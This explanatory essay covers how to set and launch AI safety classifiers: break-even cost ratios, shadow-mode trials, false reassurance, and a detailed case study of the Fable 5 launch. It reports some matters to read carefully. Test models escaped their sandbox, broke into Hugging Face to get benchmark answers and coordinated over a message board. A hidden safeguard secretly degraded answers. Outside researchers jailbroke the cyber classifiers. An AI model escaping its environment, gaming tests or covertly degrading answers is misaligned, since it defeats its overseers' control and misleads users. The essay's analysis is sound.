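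A second reason to test without safeguards is to learn how much damage someone could do by getting past them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) compared four models on chemistry knowledge that could help with weapons, and on how often they complied with dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got 70–75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right. So o1 and Gemini looked about equally safe as long as their safeguards held, but o1 would have been more useful to someone who broke them. The researchers had no access to the unprotected models, so they estimated knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal.

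Anthropic could make this comparison directly because Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In launch tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. Those tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, so they show that the safeguards were working but not how hard they were to bypass.

#### When the test does the damage

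Testing a capable model without its safeguards can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking benchmark, with the usual classifiers switched off so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The test environment could reach the outside only through a service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers (OpenAI, 2026).

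OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points to models that had learned to cheat, persisted with apparently impossible tasks and shared discoveries through an improvised message board. It does not blame haste, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorized internet access in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security incident in early July did not understand the significance of this activity, and the tests resumed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside investigation of the models' behavior, rests on six days of work at OpenAI by three people.

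Other companies had similar accidents for a simpler reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular, a contractor that helped run tests for Meta and Anthropic, wrongly gave models internet access, and the models got into outside companies' systems.

A team testing dangerous abilities needs to check first that the test environment is closed, and to have someone watching who can stop the run. If there is no time for that, skipping the test and limiting the release is better than risking an attack on somebody else.

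### Recording without acting

The last step is to run the tool on real traffic but only record what it would have done. Engineers call this shadow mode, and hospitals call it a silent trial. It shows how the tool performs on what people really write, without anyone losing access because of a mistake.

Wu's monitor needed a trial in shadow mode, where its flags were recorded but had no effect. It had flagged none of four harmless items in earlier tests, but that result is consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 53%. On its first run with real content, it flagged a star rating that appeared in about ten sources as the repetitive filler typical of a failed report. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then recorded no flags for 26 days. Without shadow mode, the same false alarm would have recurred daily and lowered the system's quality scores.

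Hiding a tool's results from staff makes a trial more informative, because the tool can't influence the decisions it predicts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a trial of a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that covered six months and 1,052 admissions. The model predicted how long each child would stay, but the doctors could not see the predictions. Had they seen them, they might have planned discharges around them and made the model look more accurate. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* supports these silent trials as a step between laboratory tests and normal use, but notes that healthcare has no standard way of running them.

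Shadow mode can also provide the large sample that a short test lacks. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic ran a new classifier this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Those flags include every false positive, so if nearly all queries were harmless, the false-positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%. This is far stronger evidence than 45 clean exam questions, but the rate is an average across users, and chemists might have had a much higher one.

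The flag rate doesn't measure misses, and counting them takes as much work here as it did with the Olympic cameras. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to read about 10,000 to find one example. With days left, the team has to estimate the catch rate from the known harmful items.

A new product has no traffic to record, so the team may have to use traffic from an older version. Shadow mode also lets harmful items through during the trial, which is acceptable if an older safeguard is still working but risky if there is none. Attackers have no reason to adapt to the tool until it starts blocking them, so its catch rate may fall after that.

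#### Deciding in advance when to switch it on

A tool's builders usually want to launch it, so it helps to set the launch conditions before anyone looks at the results. Wu required that every recurring false positive be fixed, that the monitor use almost no resources on quiet days, and that it either catch a real problem or finish the trial without raising a flag. Wu also committed in advance to reporting a quiet period as a lack of evidence, not a success.

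Preparing for the switch turned up two more faults. The program never loaded the setting that was supposed to turn the monitor on, so changing it would have done nothing. The monitor's tests had also been writing invented failures into the file that Wu planned to use as evidence. A team without time for a month-long trial can still check for both kinds of fault in a few hours.

The monitor flagged nothing in 12 recorded days after Wu switched it on, so its precision in live use is unknown. This is a small study of one system, and Wu built, judged and wrote about the monitor with Claude's help. The conditions for going live were also lenient, because the monitor met them without catching a real failure during the trial. That seems acceptable for a tool that only affects quality scores and alerts, and that its owner can turn off with one setting. A classifier that locks people out should first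 have to catch enough real harm to justify wrongly blocking some people.

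## Calculating whether an imperfect safeguard beats none

How much harm a classifier must catch to justify its mistakes depends on what would happen without it, so a team first has to choose the right alternative to compare it with. The team can then work out the amount roughly from the classifier's error rates, the base rate of harm and a judgement about how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm.

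### No tool or no release

Some threats exist whatever the team does. People will post fake videos of candidates before an election with or without a detector, so it is sensible to compare using the detector with having none, and even a weak detector may help.

In other cases, a company is willing to release something hazardous only because it has the tool. Suppose a company would not release a model with strong hacking skills without a classifier to guard it. The alternative to using the classifier is then no release, so the company has to count the harm that gets past the classifier against releasing the model.

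A company that confuses these comparisons will release too readily. Nearly any filter, even a bad one, makes a dangerous model safer than it would be with no filter. Similarly, OpenAI's age predictor could be good enough for ordinary ChatGPT but not for adult mode.

Holding a model back doesn't prevent harm that attackers would have done anyway. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore count only the harm that AI adds. They note that OpenAI also uses the concept of "marginal risk" to account for what other developers do. Accounting for other developers is reasonable for a single release, because blocking help that criminals can easily get elsewhere achieves little. But if every company reasons this way, each can use its rivals' releases to justify its own.

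### The break-even point

When the threat exists anyway, a tool does more good than harm if

b × c × B > (1 − b) × f × C + k

As before, b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-positive rate. B is the harm prevented by catching one harmful item, C is the cost of one false alarm, and k is the running cost per item screened.

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful, with a tool that catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The tool catches 800 harmful items and raises 19,980 false alarms, or about 25 for each catch. Leaving aside running costs, using the tool is better than doing nothing if B/C, the benefit of a catch divided by the harm of a false alarm, is above about 25.

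The platform could also block everything. That would stop the 200 harmful items that the tool misses, but it would also block another 979,020 harmless ones, so it beats the tool only if B/C is above about 4,900. The tool is the best of the three options when B/C is between 25 and 4,900, so the team doesn't need precise values for B and C. The ratio is probably above 25 if a false alarm delays a post by an hour and a catch prevents a fraud that would cost someone hundreds of dollars, but it may be lower if a false alarm deletes someone's account.

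B is easy to overestimate because a blocked attacker can try again. If the tool has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers may do better, since they learn from each failure. The team should estimate how many attackers the tool stops rather than how many attempts it blocks.

C depends on what happens to a flagged item. If falling back to a weaker model inconveniences a harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal, the B needed to break even is also a tenth as large, provided the weaker model doesn't help attackers much. Human review can also reduce C, but it adds running costs. At five minutes each, the 20,780 flags in the example would take about 1,730 hours to review, or more than two hours for each harmful item caught.

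Accuracy hides these judgements because it gives both errors the same weight. Because harm is rare, doing nothing would again score higher than using the tool, so a team that went by accuracy would scrap the tool even if each correct detection saved a life. For *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review papers from three machine-learning conferences, and found that at two of them more than half of the papers used accuracy to evaluate classifiers. They point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release.

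Lie detectors show how much the simple calculation can leave out. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical test, better than real polygraphs, that catches 80% of spies. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the test wrongly accuses about 200 innocent people for each spy it catches, so it breaks even if catching one spy is worth 200 false accusations. Many officials might accept that to catch a major spy. But the council warned that agencies that trusted the test might relax other security efforts, and that they could lose essential staff who failed it or refused to take it. A test that beats guesswork can therefore be worse than no test. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* notes that testing may also have benefits the catch rate leaves out, by deterring some people from spying and drawing confessions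 from others who believe the machine works.

### The same choice in medicine

Doctors often have to choose between treating everyone at risk, treating nobody, and treating only the people whom a test selects. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare these options. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

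net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w

Sensitivity is the catch rate, prevalence is the base rate and 1 − specificity is the false-positive rate. The weight w is C/B, which doctors derive from the lowest patient risk at which they would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below, accepts nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, so w is 1/9.

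Their example is a hypothetical group of men with a raised result on a prostate cancer blood test, 10% of whom have aggressive cancer. A second test finds 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 1,000 men, it finds 40 of the 100 aggressive cancers and leads to 90 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man would find the other 60 but add 810 unnecessary biopsies.

The test therefore beats doing no biopsies if missing a cancer is more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If it is more than 13.5 times as bad, giving every man a biopsy is better than using the test. At nine times as bad, the test is the best of the three options, although it misses 60% of the cancers.

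A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of these ratios, so doctors who disagree about the right one can see whether they would still choose the same option. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) note in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* that researchers can calculate the curve directly from a dataset, without the outside data on costs and preferences that a full decision analysis typically needs. If the test itself is invasive or expensive, they can subtract a "test harm", much like the running cost k.

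### An inaccurate test in Liverpool

In November 2020, Liverpool began offering rapid Covid tests to everyone in the city without symptoms. The government made the offer on October 31, and the first six sites opened on November 6. According to *Study‐design in pandemics*, the test had been evaluated little in people without symptoms, and its developers had not certified it for this use. University researchers therefore insisted that about 6,000 people also take a more accurate laboratory test.

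The rapid test missed many infections. *Sense and sensitivity* discusses pilot data from 3,026 people who took both tests, in which the rapid test found 22 of 45 infections, or 49%. *Study-design in pandemics* gives a later count of 28 out of 70, or 40%. Many observers concluded that the test was unfit for mass use.

But in the pilot data, the test wrongly flagged only about two people while finding 22 infections, so it broke even at a B/C of about 0.09. Leaving aside its running costs, the test would have been worth using even if isolating a healthy person did ten times as much harm as finding an infection did good. It also found 86% of infections in the people with the most virus, who were probably more likely to infect others.

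*Impact of community asymptomatic rapid antigen testing on covid-19 related hospital admissions* (Zhang, Barr and colleagues, 2022) compared Liverpool with a weighted mix of similar neighbourhoods elsewhere in England. It estimated that the testing programme reduced Covid admissions by 25% (95% interval 11% to 35%), or about 239 admissions, up to January 2, 2021. The publicity campaign may have caused some of this reduction by making people more careful. Still, admissions are a good outcome to measure because they also include any harm from infected people who relaxed after a negative result.

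This is a strong case for early deployment because the alternative was no mass testing of people without symptoms, and the organizers measured the misses as they went. A tool with the same catch rate but many more false alarms could easily have failed.

### Releasing a hazardous model

Not releasing a hazardous model is equivalent to blocking every request. It prevents all the harm that the model would add, but it also gives harmless users nothing. In the example, releasing the model with the tool is better than not releasing it only if B/C is below about 4,900.

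The company can also make the classifier stricter by lowering its threshold. Suppose this raises the catch rate to 99% and the false-positive rate to 20%. The classifier then stops another 190 harmful requests and blocks another 179,820 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if B/C is above about 950.

| Option, per million requests | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Best option if B/C is |
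|---|---:|---:|---|
| Release without a classifier | 0 | 0 | below 25 |
| Release with the ordinary threshold | 800 | 19,980 | 25 to 950 |
| Release with the strict threshold | 990 | 199,800 | 950 to 80,000 |
| No release | 1,000 | 999,000 | above 80,000 |

With the strict threshold available, B/C has to reach about 80,000 before not releasing is the best option, compared with 4,900 with only the ordinary threshold. This is the main argument for launching with heavy overblocking, as Anthropic did with biology questions on Fable 5. The argument depends on the strict threshold catching 99% of harmful requests. If it catches only 95%, 50 harmful requests get through instead of 10, and not releasing becomes the best option at a B/C of about 16,000. A week of testing on known attacks can't reliably show whether the catch rate for new attacks is 99% or 95%.

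Anterola and colleagues instead ask how much a company must restrict access to a model to keep the added harm below a fixed limit. For each type of attack, they multiply the expected number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success. They add up the results and multiply the total by the model's exposure, which is 1 for public access.

A model with about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion a year in harm only if its effective exposure fell to about 1.5% of public access. This implies that public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. A classifier that stopped 80% of the harm would leave exposure at 20%, about 13 times the target.

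Many of the inputs are the paper's own illustrative values, and the result depends on an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The $1 billion limit comes from laws about single incidents, not yearly totals. Because the method leaves out the benefits of releasing the model, it can show that a release is too risky by a chosen standard but not that it does more harm than good.

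### When people stop checking for themselves

So far, the calculation counts every harmful item the tool catches as a gain, but people would have spotted some of those items themselves. They may also check less carefully once they have a tool, an effect called false reassurance.

Suppose people alone spot 30% of harmful items, but spot only 10% of what remains once a tool is present. Without the tool, 700 of 1,000 harmful items get past them. A tool that catches 20% leaves 800, of which people spot 80, so 720 get through. The tool has increased the harm without raising a single false alarm. It breaks even when

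(1 − c) × 0.9 = 0.7, so c is about 22%

If people spot a share h₀ of harmful items without the tool and a share h₁ of the harmful items it misses, the tool's catch rate has to exceed (h₀ − h₁) / (1 − h₁) to beat having no tool. This assumes the items the tool misses are about as easy for people to spot as the others. If the tool mostly catches obvious cases, it needs a higher catch rate.

False reassurance matters much less for a good tool. With a catch rate of 80%, 180 harmful items get through, compared with 700 without the tool. The tool averts 520 harms rather than 800, so the break-even B/C rises from 25 to about 38. It would have risen to 36 even if people had stayed just as alert, because they would have spotted some of the harmful items without the tool.

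#### Evidence from radiology and the pandemic

Radiologists do worse when AI misleads them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays with fake AI results. For four patients with lung cancer, the fake result was "normal". The radiologists had missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI, but they missed 21% to 33% with the fake results, depending on how the researchers presented them.

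If those rates applied to all cancers, an AI would have to catch between 87% and 92% of them to avoid increasing the number missed. The threshold is this high because the radiologists did so well on their own. The estimate is rough, since it rests on five radiologists and four patients, and it assumes radiologists always act on a correct AI warning. Bernstein and colleagues also cite studies in which radiologists did better overall with AI.

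*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Early success may therefore make an immature tool more dangerous, because people start to trust it before they have seen how it fails.

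Evidence from daily life is more mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers on whether face coverings made people less careful in other ways, and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone who wore a face covering, but in five of six field experiments, they kept at least as much distance when face coverings were in use. A team therefore shouldn't assume that a tool will make people careless just because a laboratory study found this effect.

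*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that false reassurance need not cause harm. It models a rational person who knows how accurate an AI's advice is and then decides how much further checking is worthwhile. The advice never makes the person's decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as harmful and harmless, but it can if there are three. For example, if a patient might have a mild illness, a severe illness or a condition that makes treatment dangerous, the advice could make a doctor confident enough to skip tests that would have led to a better decision.

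This result offers little reassurance about an immature tool because nobody knows its accuracy well. Users may also place too much trust in whatever the tool doesn't flag. For example, labels on some posts can make readers trust unlabelled posts more (*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews the research). The team can reduce over-reliance by publishing what the tool misses, or by asking reviewers to reach their own view before they see its result. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that asking people to decide first helps.

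### When waiting is better

If a tool would already do more good than harm, delaying it loses the net benefit it would have brought in the meantime. Waiting can still be better if early use would make the improved version less useful.

This can happen, for example, when people stop trusting the tool. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation. In the main example, only about 4% of flags are correct, so reviewers could easily get into the habit of dismissing them. Suppose that launching three months early brings a net benefit of 10 units a month, but there is a 10% chance that reviewers will then ignore the finished version, which would have brought 50 units a month for two years. The early launch gains 30 units but loses an expected 120, so the team should wait.

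An early design can also become hard to replace once staff have learned to use it and contracts depend on it. The National Research Council warned that leaving decisions about screening to specialists could keep outdated policies in place, partly because professionals can come to trust their own practices too much. An enforced end date reduces this risk, and emergency authorizations for medical products offer one model.

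Waiting matters most when the tool permits a release that nobody can undo. Suppose a company expects a million requests a month, with the same mix as before and the ordinary threshold. It thinks there is a 60% chance that B/C is 1,000 and a 40% chance that it is 10,000. Releasing the model gains about 779,000 a month in the first case and loses about 1,021,000 in the second, where one unit is the value of answering one harmless request. The expected gain is 59,000 a month, so releasing at once looks worthwhile.

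But suppose a one-month study would reveal the true ratio. If the company releases the model for download immediately and can't take it back, the expected gain over a year is about 0.7 million. If it waits for the study and releases only if the ratio is 1,000, the expected gain is about 5.1 million. The expected gain from waiting is about seven times larger, even though releasing immediately also has a positive expected value.

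If the company can withdraw the model at no cost, releasing it at once and running the study in parallel is worth about 5.2 million, slightly more than waiting. Early deployment is therefore much easier to defend when the company can reverse it. But withdrawing the model does not repair harm already done, and if a catastrophe is possible, even one month of deployment may be too long.

Waiting for information is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw each other's forecasts and the results of a randomized trial on how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. The range of their biological risk estimates then narrowed notably. This suggests that a well-chosen experiment can help settle a dispute about B before a release, although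 people can agree and still be wrong.

### Unknown harms, unequal costs and rights

One objection is that nobody knows B for a rare catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. Forecasts can provide a starting point. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had protections against jailbreaks and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

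A fall from 1.25% to 0.4% means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year. If the safeguards wrongly blocked 10 million harmless requests a year, that would be about 12,000 blocked requests for each expected death averted. The true figure could be very different, because the forecast combines AI safeguards with DNA screening and most of the experts have already underestimated AI progress. They expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

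The team can therefore try a range of values. If the benefit were ten times smaller, the safeguard would block 120,000 requests for each expected death it averted. At one wasted minute each, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, which most people would surely accept to save a life. The decision would become difficult if some of the blocked requests came from researchers whose work would save lives. The team would then need to find out who was being blocked, and a better estimate of epidemic risk might matter less.

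Flores and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating a classifier over the range of cost ratios that experts find plausible. If one option is best over the whole range, the team doesn't need an exact ratio. If the best option changes within the range, the calculation can't determine which to choose, but refusing to choose a ratio doesn't help. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg point out that nobody can use a risk score to make a decision without some idea of what counts as a high risk. A company that chooses the strict threshold in the example is acting as if B/C were above 950, even if it has never discussed the number.

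#### Who bears the cost

The total can also hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose chemists send 2% of the harmless requests in the example but receive half of the false alarms. The classifier then blocks 50% of their harmless requests and about 1% of everyone else's. The overall false-positive rate is still 2% and the break-even ratio is unchanged, but the product is nearly useless for chemists. The burden can also become more unequal over time. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) warns that sophisticated people may adapt to a safeguard while ordinary users continue to bear its false positives.

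A team can calculate the error rates and resulting harms for each group it expects to be affected. The National Research Council suggested a table that lists each policy's consequences separately, including false accusations and the number of spies who remain, before combining them. Such a table doesn't settle how to weigh harm to chemists against harm to potential victims, but it shows the tradeoff that an average would hide. It may also reveal a less harmful option, such as giving verified chemists a different threshold.

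The hardest objection is that some harms should not be weighed against benefits at all. If a tool leads to someone's unjust arrest or dismissal, small benefits to thousands of others may not justify it, even if they add up to more. One reply is to rule out any option that violates people's rights, then use the calculation to choose among the rest. The French video trial did something like this by barring individual decisions based on the software alone. A company could likewise refuse to use a classifier that bans people without an appeal, however favourable the ratio of benefit to harm.

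Limits don't remove every conflict, because people may also have a right to protection from the harm the tool would prevent. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept on each side. For security screening, the National Research Council thought elected officials or people they appoint should make such decisions. AI companies often make them alone and shortly before a launch, so they should at least publish the relative weight they gave each type of error when setting their threshold, and let the people who bear the errors challenge it.

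## Choosing how much to block at a product launch

A company usually has to decide how cautious its classifiers should be just before a launch, when it knows least about how they will perform. Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a well-documented example. The company deliberately blocked many requests it thought were harmless, explained why, and changed the safeguards three times in the next two months.

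### Threshold, safety margin and fallback

A company can widen its safety margin by lowering a classifier's threshold so that it blocks more, or by training the classifier to treat more subjects as off limits. If the company later wants to block less, retraining the classifier on more detailed rules takes longer than raising the threshold, but unlike raising the threshold, it can reduce false positives without missing more harm. Recognising biology is also much easier than recognising dangerous biology, so a team short of time can get a broad classifier ready sooner than a precise one.

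A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that many jailbreaks unblock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier starts blocking well short of the dangerous requests, someone who gets slightly past it will probably reach something harmless. However, a wide margin also blocks people whose legitimate work is close to those dangerous requests.

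The company also has to decide whether to refuse a flagged request, reroute it to a weaker model, or log it and answer anyway. Refusing and rerouting both keep the stronger model's help from an attacker, and rerouting inconveniences a wrongly flagged user much less. With logging, harmless users lose only some privacy. Logging can work against harms that take many requests, because the company can close the account partway through, but it is too late if a single answer is dangerous.

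Anthropic used all three for Fable 5. According to its launch announcement, its apps rerouted flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model, and told the user. Developers using Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had turned on rerouting, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to leave its private questions on Anthropic's servers.

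### June 9: launching with most biology blocked

Earlier Claude models had classifiers that blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the new model was below the company's risk threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards. Anthropic also wanted to launch as soon as it could, so it rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry.

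For cybersecurity, Anthropic made the safety margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. The cyber safeguard uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to screen all traffic. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate, larger language model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation. This keeps running costs down because the larger model processes only part of the traffic. The larger model can also correct the probe's false positives, but it never receives the harmful requests that the probe misses.

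Anthropic tested the safeguard on 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns. The attempts covered only 41 flaws, so they are weaker evidence than attempts on 410 different flaws would be. In a harder test, an automated attacker tried repeatedly to get models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 5% of tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards.

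Human experts at the UK's AI Security Institute got further, finding a jailbreak that worked on single questions about hacking within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete long tasks. Anthropic wrote that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, not to be unbreakable. This standard is reasonable only if the company can spot an attacker and respond within those days, which is one reason it wanted to keep the traffic.

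Users soon complained about the blocking. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes a user who found that Fable 5 rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a largely favourable review on the forum LessWrong, reports that the reviewer couldn't ask the model about its own system card. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". In the 120-question test, the classifiers blocked every high-school biology question.

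Some of these blocks were mistakes, and others followed company policy. The company needs to know which are which, because it can end the policy blocks by changing its rules, but it needs a better classifier to fix the mistakes.

### Five percent of sessions

Anthropic's figure for how often the safeguards triggered, under 5%, counts sessions, not requests. A session can contain one request or several hundred, and a single flag is enough for it to count. If each request has an independent chance p of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

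1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 0.5%.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one flag |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

If a typical session has ten requests, classifiers that interrupt 5% of sessions might flag only one request in 200. If flags were independent, the same classifiers would interrupt most sessions of 200 requests, which are common when an AI agent works alone for hours. But flags depend on the kind of work, so someone who writes tax software may never see one, while a virologist may see one on nearly every request.

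The average can also understate how much work the flags affect. For example, a product might have 95 short sessions of five requests each and five long sessions of 200 each, with flags in all the long sessions and none of the short ones. Only 5% of sessions would have a flag, but they would contain 68% of the requests.

Independent testers found rates well above 5%. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long automated tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. It scored Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures, so the classifiers must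 have refused at least 37% of them. Like the 120-question test, these benchmarks contain more science than ordinary use, and many of their tasks are longer.

A fallback also does more damage in the middle of a long task. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. A developer who left an agent running overnight could easily miss it, although Anthropic describes the rerouting as visible.

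The system card reports much lower rates, but they cover only refusals. On a test of harmless but sensitive requests across 16 policy areas, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's app. A request that Opus 4.8 answered after a reroute presumably counts as answered, so the test is weak evidence of how often harmless users lost access to the stronger model.

### June 11: a hidden safeguard becomes visible

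At launch, Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. It worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Unlike the biology and cyber classifiers, this safeguard did not notify users when it was triggered. Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made its answers worse by methods such as altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal computations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed the safeguard in the 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

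Anthropic hid the safeguard to save time, according to the company's explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Users who can see that a safeguard has triggered can change a request bit by bit until it gets through. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover many variations, so it takes time to build and catches more harmless requests. A hidden one doesn't give attackers this feedback, so Anthropic could make it narrower and ship it quickly "with very few false positives".

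This is a real advantage, but hiding the safeguard makes each false positive much more harmful. Someone who gets an openly rerouted answer can rephrase the question, appeal or use another product, while someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may trust it and build on it. A researcher comparing models could publish a wrong result. At 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard would affect 300 requests in every million, and users who sent harmless ones wouldn't know to report the problem. The company would lose complaints that would help it find false positives, and outsiders couldn't check its claim that they are rare.

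Critics included people who usually support AI safety work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while undermining others' attempts to do the same. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to reroute biology and cyber requests openly, even if this frustrated users, but asked why it had not treated AI research in the same way.

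By June 11, Anthropic had agreed to make the safeguards visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and began visibly rerouting flagged requests to Opus 4.8, with a reason given for each refusal on the API. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company's developer account, ClaudeDevs, warned that this would cause more false positives for a while, because people can more easily work around a safeguard they can see. It also explained how to report or appeal a wrong flag. Accepting more false positives to make the safeguards visible seems right, since users can respond to a block they know about. Willison wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI research altogether.

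### June 12: the government bars foreign users

Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Friday, June 12, three days after the launch. The controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

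The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check people's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to do this and had not previously been told of a national security threat.

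According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. This is a serious argument when a model has dangerous skills that no other model has. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed no such skills. It tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

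On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger argument. The system card disclosed on launch day that the UK institute could already get past the safeguards in limited ways, so another narrow jailbreak was not surprising. The government could have decided before the launch whether it would tolerate such jailbreaks. It may have had other information, but the letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern.

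The wide safety margin probably made the dispute harder to settle. Anthropic said the behaviour the researchers unlocked was routine defensive work that it had blocked out of caution. When a company blocks something it considers harmless, anyone who gets past the block can truthfully report that the safeguard failed. The company then has to persuade people that what it blocked was never very dangerous.

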